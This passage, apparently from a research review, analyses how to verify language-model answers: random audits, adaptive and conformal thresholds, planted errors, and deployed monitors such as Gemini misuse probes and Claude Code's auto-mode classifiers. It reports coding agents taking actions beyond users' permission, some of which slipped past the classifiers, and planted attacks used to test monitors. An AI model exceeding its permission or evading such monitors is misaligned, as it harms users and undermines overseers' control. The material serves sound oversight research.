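An operator who closely checks only flagged answers doesn't find out how many of the others are wrong. The miss rate in the earlier example could therefore rise from 30% to 80% while the operator's usual figures barely changed. To notice such a failure, the operator has to closely check some unflagged answers too, or rely on indirect evidence such as a change in the queries.

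### What a small random audit adds

Before the shift in the example, 30 of the 800 unflagged answers were wrong, so a random audit of 20 of them finds about one error. After the shift, 240 of the 800 are wrong, and the same audit finds about six. If the operator audits 20 unflagged answers in every batch of 1,000 queries and treats three or more errors as an alarm, there will be a false alarm in about 4% of batches before the shift, and the operator will detect the shift in about 96% of batches after it.

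The audit also gives a rough estimate of the miss rate. Six errors in 20 suggest that about 240 of the unflagged answers are wrong. Adding the 60 wrong answers that were flagged gives a total of about 300, so the trigger missed about 80% of the wrong answers. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 88%, but even 61% is far above 30%.

A second language model is a poor auditor, because it may accept the same wrong answers as the first.

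A false-alarm rate of 4% also means about one false alarm in every 27 batches, so an operator who checks every batch needs a test that accounts for repeated checks. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses such a running test to detect whether a model's average error has risen too far above its level under normal conditions.

### Ruling out rare errors

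If a share *r* of unflagged answers is wrong, the chance that *n* random audits find no errors is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*. An operator who finds no errors in *n* audits can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. For example, with no errors in 300 audits, that limit is about 1%.

Audits in practice are often much smaller. In *RealCompanion* (2026), a dataset of conversations, a model flagged doubtful entries, and a manual check of 50 unflagged entries found no defects. If those 50 were a random sample, up to 6% of the unflagged entries could be defective. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026) describes a gate that screened Portuguese texts for fluency. A native speaker then compared two random samples of 60 texts with the English originals and found one error in each sample that the gate had passed.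 One error in 60 is 1.7%, but the true rate could be nearly 8%.

The formula also assumes that the audited answers are independent. Experts checked 209 of the generated mathematics questions in *VeRA* (2026) and found no errors, which gives an upper limit of 1.4% on the error rate. Many of the questions were variants produced by the same program, so one mistake could affect several of them. Counting each family of variants once raises the limit to 2.0%.

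Ruling out rare, severe errors takes many audits. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful output on one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of passing a 313-prompt safety test with no failures. Ruling out a rate that high takes about 3,000 prompts with no harmful outputs. An operator who audits 20 answers a day would need 150 days, and if the queries changed during that time, the early audits would no longer apply to the current system.

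Exact checks can reduce the number of clean audits needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers programs for which a proof covers all but a share *w* of cases. Only the remaining cases need sampling, so about 3*w*/*r* clean samples are enough. If a program could fully verify 90% of a system's answers, the operator would need about 300 clean audits of the rest instead of 3,000.

### Selective Strong Verification

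Kiyani and colleagues build random audits into the trigger. Their method, Selective Strong Verification, starts from the two-threshold rule described earlier, which accepts high-scoring drafts, rejects low-scoring ones and sends the rest to the strong check. The method also sends the strong check a small random share of the drafts that the rule would accept or reject outright, and follows the check's verdict on them. It adjusts the thresholds after every strong check.

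The operator sets a target α for the share of wrong drafts that the system accepts without a strong check, which is the trigger's miss rate, and a target β for the share of right drafts that it rejects without a strong check.

When the strong check finds that a draft is wrong, the upper threshold moves up by η(1 − α)/*q* if the draft scored above it, and down by ηα/*q* if not. η sets the step size, and *q* is the probability of a strong check at that score, which is 1 between the thresholds and the audit rate outside them. When the strong check finds that a draft is right, a mirror-image rule moves the lower threshold.

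Suppose α is 0.1, η is 0.01 and the system audits a tenth of the drafts it would otherwise accept. Each audited wrong draft above the upper threshold then raises that threshold by 0.09, and each wrong draft between the two thresholds lowers it by 0.001. If 100 of 1,000 wrong drafts score above the upper threshold and the other 900 score between the two, the system audits about 10 of the 100. Those 10 raise the threshold by 0.9 in total, and the 900 lower it by 0.9. The threshold therefore stays roughly constant when a tenth of wrong drafts score above it, and rises when more do. Dividing by the audit rate *q* makes each audited draft count for itself and the nine like it that the system accepted unchecked.

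Without the random audits, this correction could stop. If the weak check began to score almost every draft above the upper threshold, the system would run almost no strong checks, and the threshold would stay too low however many errors got through.

The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the miss rate is at most α + Δ, where

Δ = (1 + 2η/*q*) / (η*N*) + √(2 log(4/δ) / (*Nq*)) + log(4/δ) / (3*Nq*).

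*N* is the number of wrong drafts so far, and *q* is now the lowest audit rate. The same bound holds for wrongful rejections, with β in place of α and *N* as the number of right drafts. The theorem assumes nothing about the queries, the model or the weak check, so it covers novel queries and even queries that depend on earlier verdicts. It does assume that the strong check's verdict is correct.

The allowance Δ is large at first. With 500 wrong drafts, a 10% audit rate, and η and δ both at 0.05, it is 0.53, so a target of 10% guarantees only that the miss rate is below 63%. With 50,000 wrong drafts, Δ falls to about 0.04, but a system that gets a tenth of its answers wrong reaches that number only after half a million answers. The method did far better than this bound in the experiments, where wrongful acceptances on mathematics ended between 4.7% and 5.3% with targets of 5%.

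Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles and competition mathematics. GPT-4o-mini wrote the drafts and DeepSeek-Chat was the weak check. For Sudoku, the model proposed one digit at a time, and the strong check was a program that knew the solution.

| Task and policy | Problems solved | Strong checks per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, weak check only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Sudoku, selective, 10% targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
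| Sudoku, selective, 1% targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Sudoku, strong check on everything | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Hardest mathematics, selective | 60% | 2 |
| Hardest mathematics, strong check on everything | 63.5% | 2.8 |

On Sudoku, the method used 46% fewer strong checks, and the share of puzzles solved fell by only 1.1 percentage points. On the hardest mathematics problems, it used 29% fewer strong checks, and accuracy fell by 3.5 points. The weak check was worse at separating right from wrong answers on these problems, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.88 on easy ones, and more of its scores fell in the uncertain middle. The method therefore reduces strong checks least on hard queries. The mathematics test also used GPT-4o to compare each answer with a known solution, which a deployed system would not have.

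### How an average can hide a failing group

The main objection to this guarantee is that it covers the average over all queries, a limit that Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 wrong drafts answer a new kind of query. The system could accept all 50, a miss rate of 100% on the new queries, and still meet an overall target of 10% as long as it accepted no more than 50 of the other 950.

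*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a paper on errors when language models call software tools, gives the general rule that an overall error limit of α allows an error rate of up to α/*p* within a group that makes up a share *p* of the cases. A 10% limit thus allows a 50% error rate in a group that makes up a fifth of the cases, and gives no protection to a group that makes up less than a tenth.

The average also covers the system's whole history. If the system misses 1,000 of its first 10,000 wrong answers and then all of the next 500, its overall miss rate rises only from 10% to 14%. An operator can see a sudden failure sooner by tracking recent audits separately.

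Ordinary random audits have the same weakness, because they include few answers from any small group. Suppose an operator audits 200 of 10,000 unflagged answers, 500 of which come from unusual-looking queries. A simple random sample includes about 10 of those 500, and 10 clean audits are consistent with an error rate as high as 26%. If the operator instead audits 100 unusual queries and 100 ordinary ones, clean results limit the error rate to about 3% in each group. For ordinary queries, that is a weaker limit than the 1.6% that the simple random sample's 190 or so audits would give. To estimate the overall error rate from the split sample, the operator has to weight each error by the number of answers it represents.

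Another remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group to control the errors within it. The earlier study of cost groups also used separate thresholds, but to place checks more efficiently. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* shows that controlling errors by group removes the factor of 1/*p* and leaves only the effect of changes within each group. But the operator has to know the groups in advance and have marked answers from each. Showing that the error rate is below 1% in each of 20 groups would take about 6,000 audits that find no errors, and a new kind of query would still have no threshold.

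### Verifying a stream that changes

The October 2026 paper *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* tests what happens when query difficulty keeps changing, by alternating blocks of easy and hard problems with both error targets set at 20%. Its system chose between two small weak verifiers, each with its own pair of thresholds, and gradually favoured the one that agreed with the strong check at a lower cost. The score also depended on how many other drafts for the same question gave the same answer.

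The table compares this system with Selective Strong Verification using each verifier alone. It shows the share of wrong drafts that each system accepted without a strong check.

| Dataset | Qwen2-1.5B alone | Qwen2.5-3B alone | Both verifiers, with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77% | 58% | 16% |
| Logic puzzles | 56% | 84% | 18% |
| Trivia | 40% | 33% | 20% |
| Algebra | 48% | 26% | 14% |

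Selective Strong Verification missed its target in all eight runs, probably in part because each stream had only 200 to 600 problems, which left little feedback for correcting the thresholds. The theorem also allows large deviations from the target in streams that short. The verifiers were weak too. On competition mathematics, they gave wrong answers an average score of about 0.83.

The new system met its target on all four datasets and had the lowest total cost. It also met the target on competition mathematics when the difficulty changed with every problem. However, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing between verifiers and how much from the agreement signal, which the single-verifier systems lacked. The streams also alternated between two familiar levels of difficulty within one subject, so they provide little evidence about how the system handles a new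 kind of query.

When a random audit finds a wrong answer, Selective Strong Verification rejects it, while the newer system uses the verdict only to adjust its thresholds and still accepts the answer. An operator could easily change the newer system to reject such answers too.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods usually set a threshold before launch, using calibration data, which are answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies a version that tries thresholds from the strictest to the most lenient. At each threshold, it takes the *n* calibration answers that the system would release, measures their error rate *e*, and tests whether

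*e* + √(log(2/δ) / (2*n*)) ≤ α.

The procedure stops at the first threshold that fails and keeps the last one that passed. Suppose the error limit α is 10% and δ, the allowed chance of exceeding that limit, is 0.1. A threshold that releases 500 calibration answers with 3% errors passes, because the error rate plus the margin for sampling error is 8.5%. If the next threshold releases 600 answers with 6% errors, it fails because its total is 11%. The operator keeps the first threshold and can say with 90% confidence that at most 10% of released answers will be wrong. This limits the error rate among released answers, not the miss rate.

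The guarantee depends on new queries resembling the calibration data. For a related guarantee, *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) shows that the limit on the error rate can rise by as much as the difference between the old and new distributions. If a fifth of the new queries are of a kind absent from the calibration data, a limit of 10% rises to 30%. Even without a shift, that guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit.

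A trigger can stop working when the operator changes the prompt, even if users' queries stay the same. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports results for a threshold tuned on default prompts with a 10% error limit. When the prompt also asked the model to reason step by step, 20.3% of released answers were wrong. Recalibrating on answers to the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%. Switching to formal wording did not cause this problem. Any prompt change is therefore a reason to test the threshold again.

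Kotte tested fixed thresholds on six open models. When the data were kept in their original order to imitate gradual change, fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 cases. An adaptive version, which adjusts the threshold based on feedback about whether released answers were right, missed it in one. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, both versions missed a 10% target in 14 of 16 cases.

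No threshold could have met that target without holding back a large share of the answers, because the models got 40% to 84% of the new questions wrong. If a share μ of drafts is wrong, even a perfect trigger has to hold back at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all drafts to meet a target of α. In the running example, 30% of drafts are wrong after the shift, so a 10% target requires holding back at least 22%. A system that always holds back 20% can't meet that target, however good its signal is.

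Kotte also proves that if a system learns only whether its released answers were right, and the queries can change in any way, no method can release any answers and keep their error rate below the target at all times. The system needs feedback on withheld answers too. A monitor with that feedback met the target in all 16 transfers between datasets, because it withheld answers whenever it could not show that releasing them was safe. The theorem of Kiyani and colleagues is consistent with this limit, because their method also audits drafts it would reject and their bound allows many early errors.

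Operators also need to check what a guarantee covers. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) compared rules for withholding answers in nine shifted environments, with a 10% limit on errors among released answers. One common conformal method broke the limit in 14 of 27 tests with a small model and 9 of 27 with a larger one. A rule that applied its limit directly to released answers broke it in 5 and 3 tests, respectively. The conformal method guarantees only that a set of candidate answers will usually include the right one, which does little to limit the error rate among the answers the system releases.

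### Fallback signals and shift alarms

Falling back to an untrained signal can limit the damage when a trigger fails, though it doesn't reveal the failure. Stacey and colleagues tested a combination of a probe and the answer's probability. For Gemma-2-9B on short answers, the combination scored 0.64 on their scale after the larger shifts, the same as the untrained signal, while the probe alone scored 0.11 to 0.30.

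On long answers, the fallback made results worse even on familiar data. It scored 0.20 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.03 for Gemma, compared with 0.32 for the probe alone on both models. The method also ranks each score against the whole test set. A live system handles queries one at a time, so it would have to compare each score with stored ones. Once the system relies on the answer's probability, it will also miss wrong answers that have a high probability.

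A shift alarm compares recent queries with earlier ones and alerts the operator when they differ. It needs no marked answers, so it can do this before anyone has found an error. But queries can change without making the model less accurate. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models that make predictions from tables of data, shows that the change in accuracy depends on how many inputs move into the region where the model makes mistakes. An alarm can't measure this number without marked answers.

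The paper's first alarm stayed silent only half the time, on average, when a shift was harmless. Also requiring a drop in the model's confidence raised this to 83%. But that requirement would suppress true alarms if the model were overconfident, and the failures described in the previous section often involve confident errors.

Another approach is to train a second model to estimate the first one's errors, then monitor that estimate. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) credits this approach to Amoukou and colleagues (2024). Monitoring estimated errors is a more direct way to look for harm, but an error estimator does the same job as a trigger and may fail on the same unfamiliar inputs.

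### Planted errors

An operator can also plant queries or answers whose correct verdict is already known. This tests the trigger and the checks without an expert, and it can cover rare, severe errors that random audits might take months to find.

Success on planted errors overstates how well a system finds real ones. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested a gate for a system that answers questions by querying databases. The gate can show an answer, add a warning or withhold it. They planted eight kinds of error in right answers, with 60 examples of each. The gate withheld every planted error that fixed rules covered, such as a reference to a table that doesn't exist, and 70% to 90% of those that a language model had to judge. But it withheld only 43.7% of the system's own wrong answers, along with 35.7% of its right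 ones.

Real errors are often valid queries with the wrong meaning. In the paper's illustrative example, a user asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The system counts the rows whose location column names the state and answers 2. The true number is 213, but the count misses most of the sites because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. An operator who didn't know about the column would be unlikely to plant this error.

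Planted errors can show developers where a check is weak. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes an automated software pipeline tested with several kinds of planted errors. The checks always caught the obvious ones, such as a report about something that didn't exist. In the first round, they caught 33% of one subtler kind and 67% of another. By round 163, after developers had added more checks, they caught all of both. This shows that the developers closed the known gaps, but because the planted errors guided the repairs, the results are weaker evidence about other errors.

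A fixed set of planted queries can reveal changes in the system, such as a new prompt or a faulty update, but not changes in what users ask, since the planted queries stay the same. The table compares the safeguards on four kinds of silent failure.

| Safeguard | Many queries become harder | A small novel group fails | The right answer to an old question changes | A new prompt upsets the trigger |
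|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit, alone or within Selective Strong Verification | Detects it quickly | May miss it unless audits target unusual queries | Detects it if such questions are common | Detects it |
| Fixed conformal threshold | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it until someone recalibrates |
| Separate threshold for each group | Misses it without fresh marked answers | Helps only if the group already has marked answers | Misses it | Misses it until someone recalibrates |
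| Fallback to an untrained signal | May limit the damage if the queries look different and the answers are short | Same as for harder queries | Misses it | Uncertain |
| Shift alarm on queries | Detects it if the queries look different | Usually misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Planted queries | Misses it | Detects it only if someone planted similar queries | Detects it only if someone updates the planted set | Detects it if the planted queries use the new prompt |

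A random audit can find changed answers only if the auditor has current information. An auditor who relies on last year's documents would also accept the previous chief executive's name.

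## What deployed systems show

Deployed systems have to cope with outages, changing users and tired reviewers as well as hard questions. Companies have published some evidence from live systems, but much of it covers how often closer checks were triggered or how users reacted, rather than how many wrong answers reached users.

### The GPT-5 router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it used a router to choose between a fast model for most questions and a slower one that reasons at length. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". The router gave harder queries more reasoning, but it did not assign them extra checks.

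GPT-5's router failed on launch day. In a post copied to Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been down for "a chunk of the day", which made the model seem "way dumber". He also promised to adjust the decision boundary so that users would get the right model more often, and to make it clearer which model was answering. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) describes these promises as a response to users' complaints.

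A badly placed decision boundary is harder for users to notice than a router outage. An outage affects a large share of hard questions at once, while a bad boundary sends only some of them to the fast model, and each user sees just a few of the results. Altman's promise to adjust the boundary suggests that the router had been choosing badly even when it worked, but he gave no figures for how often.

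OpenAI trained the router continuously on three signals: when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. Users tend to switch when an answer looks poor, so the first two signals contain little information about wrong answers that read well. Measured correctness could fill that gap, but the announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI measured it or for how many queries. Ordinary logs are also limited because they contain only the chosen model's answer to each query. Moslem and Kelleher explain that developers usually train routers on data in which every model has answered every query, and that they need a statistical correction to learn from logs instead.

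According to the launch figures, GPT-5's responses to typical ChatGPT prompts, with web search on, were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. With reasoning, they were about 80% less likely to contain one than those of o3, an earlier reasoning model. These figures compare models, so they don't show how often the router gave a quick answer to a question that needed a slow one. Benchmark studies of routers can count such mistakes because they run every model on every question.

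OpenAI soon let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes, after some had criticised the routing as opaque and unreliable, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* puts more weight on users' preference for speed. It also reports that use of reasoning had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. These figures do not measure whether answers improved.

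By June 2026, automatic switching was again a general feature, and users could turn it off (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*). Two months later, OpenAI introduced a slider for paying users to set the amount of reasoning and a "Think" button for free users (*Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). By late November 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers on the web had no automatic setting (OpenAI, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*). Business customers still had one, which added reasoning while the fast mode was selected (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Business models and limits*).

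Many users now decide for themselves which queries get closer checking. They know how much a mistake would matter, but people's sense of difficulty only loosely predicts where a model will fail. This does not prove that the router chose worse than users do, because OpenAI has not published a comparison.

Some automatic triggers based on the subject of a message lasted longer. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that moved individual sensitive and emotional messages to a reasoning model, according to a statement by its head of ChatGPT that Willison quotes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* still mentions automatic routing for safety and personal finance in older models, and for workspaces set up for medical use. These triggers respond to how much harm a bad answer could do, which a difficulty score doesn't measure.

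### A cheap monitor for Gemini

Companies have published fuller error rates for monitors that look for misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that screen prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests to help with cyberattacks. The system treats prompts with low probe scores as harmless and those with high scores as harmful, and sends those in between to a language model. The two thresholds have the same form as those in the rule that Kiyani and colleagues derived for checking drafts, though this system screens prompts.

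The table gives error rates for three probes and two language models. A false alarm is a harmless prompt that the monitor treats as harmful, and a miss is a harmful prompt that it lets through. All three probes were trained on short prompts only.

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | False alarms, very long prompts | Misses, short prompts | Misses, long prompts |
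|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% |

The first two probes failed almost completely on longer prompts, although little in their results on short prompts suggested they would. The selected probe avoids this by scoring short stretches of text separately and using the highest score, so a few suspicious words are not averaged out over the whole prompt. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, lowering its miss rate on them to 1.3%, but took 22 times as much compute. These results give some support to premise 4, though the developers knew which shift to prepare for.

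The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash also made different mistakes. The probe raised fewer false alarms than Flash on harmless security questions but more on ordinary prompts. When Flash checked the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, the system's overall error was lower than that of either monitor alone. Sending Flash more prompts than the best amount raised the error again, perhaps because Flash then overruled the probe on prompts it had judged correctly. The margins of uncertainty mostly overlap, so the evidence for this pattern is only suggestive.

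As the second stage, Flash gave a better combination of false alarms and misses than Pro, a larger model, at every level of cost. Pro raised fewer false alarms but missed nearly twice as many short harmful prompts.

The overall error counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a miss, because harmful prompts are rare. Suppose 100 of a million short prompts are harmful. The selected probe alone would flag about 91 of them and about 7,000 harmless prompts, so only about 1.3% of flagged prompts would be harmful. A second stage would then be needed mainly to clear the harmless prompts that the probe flagged.

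Google has deployed probes in Gemini based on this work, but the published rates come from test sets. Some of the harmless test prompts came from real user traffic, but experts wrote or selected the harmful ones, and a program built the long ones. The miss rate on real harmful prompts could therefore be higher or lower than the published rate.

### Two filters in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In its "auto mode", software decides whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several levels of checking. Fixed rules allow actions classed as low-risk, such as reading a file. A language model checks the rest, first giving a one-word verdict under instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the same model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

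| Test data | Error measured | First filter alone | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second filter checks only what the first one blocked, so it can correct false alarms but can't catch dangerous actions that the first filter missed. It removed about 95% of the false alarms. It also made harmful flips, releasing about 11% of the dangerous real actions that the first filter had caught.

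Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous, adding the second filter lets about 10 more of them through and prevents about 8,100 needless blocks. If 10,000 are dangerous, it lets about 1,000 more through and prevents about 7,300 needless blocks, a much worse tradeoff. An operator should therefore not copy a threshold from a setting where dangerous actions are rare to one where they are common.

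The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test with a much worse result. In 128 constructed scenarios, auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions (81%) that exceeded the user's permission and blocked 20% of acceptable ones. Constructed scenarios are likely to be harder than normal use, and another Claude model judged the actions, with human verification.

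In that test, the miss rate was 70% among actions that reached the language model. The reported totals imply that about 51 of the 115 misses never reached it because the fixed rules had already released them, so improving the model's judgment could not have caught them. These misses correspond to the wrong answers that an ordinary trigger fails to flag.

Reports from customers are harder to interpret. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the payroll company Gusto reports that about 10% of its sessions included a blocked action, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if false alarms occur on 0.4% of actions and a session has about 26 actions, around 10% of sessions would include a block even if no action were ever dangerous. Because the figure includes any false alarms, it can't show how many dangers the classifier caught.

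Anthropic also had an outside group, Apollo Research, test whether repairs to its classifier carried over to new cases. Apollo planted attacks in recorded coding sessions, Anthropic strengthened the classifier against one set, and Apollo then tested it on another set Anthropic had not seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught before. This is better evidence than a retest on the same planted errors, though the attacks were still artificial.

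### How people respond to flags

Many systems send flagged answers to a person, assuming that the person is the strong check. Anthropic tested that assumption with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment and approved or rejected Claude Code's commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a harmless request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

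| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943 of the commands, six more than the classifier alone. The testers rejected 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where their help was most needed. People and models can therefore make the same errors, much as two models do.

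Repeated requests seem to wear people down. Early in a session the testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they caught about 5%. The classifier's rate did not change. Part of the decline may have another cause. For example, testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

Fewer false alarms would delay that decline. A person would see 50 harmless requests after about 590 harmless actions if the system sent them everything Claude Code's first filter blocked, and after about 12,500 if it sent only what both filters blocked. The experiment doesn't show whether people also stay more alert when a larger share of the flags is correct, because nearly all the requests its testers saw were harmless.

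In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to act but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more carefully. The difference fits that explanation, but plans may also need changes more often than single commands do. An operator could test the idea by planting known errors in a few large decisions and in many small ones, then comparing how often reviewers catch them.

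These results come from Anthropic, which sells the classifier, and they probably understate how careful people are with their own work, because the testers had no code of their own at risk. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for either side in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer who rejected every command would have caught all the dangerous ones.

Real sessions also provide some evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, a model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged trivial incidents more often in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if serious harm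 were equally common in both modes across all sessions.

None of this shows whether people relax when a system leaves an answer unflagged. Testing that would mean showing two groups of reviewers the same wrong answers and telling one group that a trigger had checked the answers and flagged none. If people do relax, a trigger makes users less likely to catch the errors it misses. Reviewers can also trust a system too little, as did the physicians in the study by Wu and colleagues, who left out valuable recommendations that the AI had made.

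### A randomised trial in breast screening

The best randomised evidence for selective checking comes from medicine. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women (Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, January 2026), an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that decided how many radiologists read it. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the comparison group, with no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. Selective checking therefore did better than uniform checking and took less of the radiologists' time, as premise 3 requires.

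Many cancers that screening misses show up before the next appointment, so the trial could use them to estimate misses. They were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The figures imply that for every 100 such cancers in the comparison group, screening there found about 282. For the same number of women in the AI group, there were 88 such cancers and screening found about 363. Screening with AI therefore found about 81 more cancers, but only 12 fewer appeared between appointments. Some of the other extra cancers it found would probably have been detected at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm, so the benefit to patients is less certain than the gain in detection.

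The result applies only partly to language models. The AI both chose which scans were read twice and marked scans for the radiologists, and the trial can't separate the two effects. If the radiologists read unmarked scans less carefully, the gains elsewhere outweighed the harm on average. The AI was also an image model with one narrow task and a slowly changing population, whereas a chatbot's users can ask new kinds of questions at any time.

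The scans the AI rated low-risk still went to a radiologist. In most of the language-model systems described so far, an unflagged answer goes straight to the user. The trial supports giving risky cases a second expert reading, but it provides no evidence about leaving the other cases without any expert review.

None of these deployments is a field trial comparing selective with uniform checking of language-model answers. Such a trial would randomly assign queries to each policy, then have experts judge a random sample of released and withheld answers from both groups without knowing which policy had handled them. The experts would need to judge about 2,600 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 7.8%, the gain in the original example of 1,000 answers. They would need about 78,000 from each group to have the same chance of detecting a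 fall in the severe-error rate from 0.15% to 0.1%.
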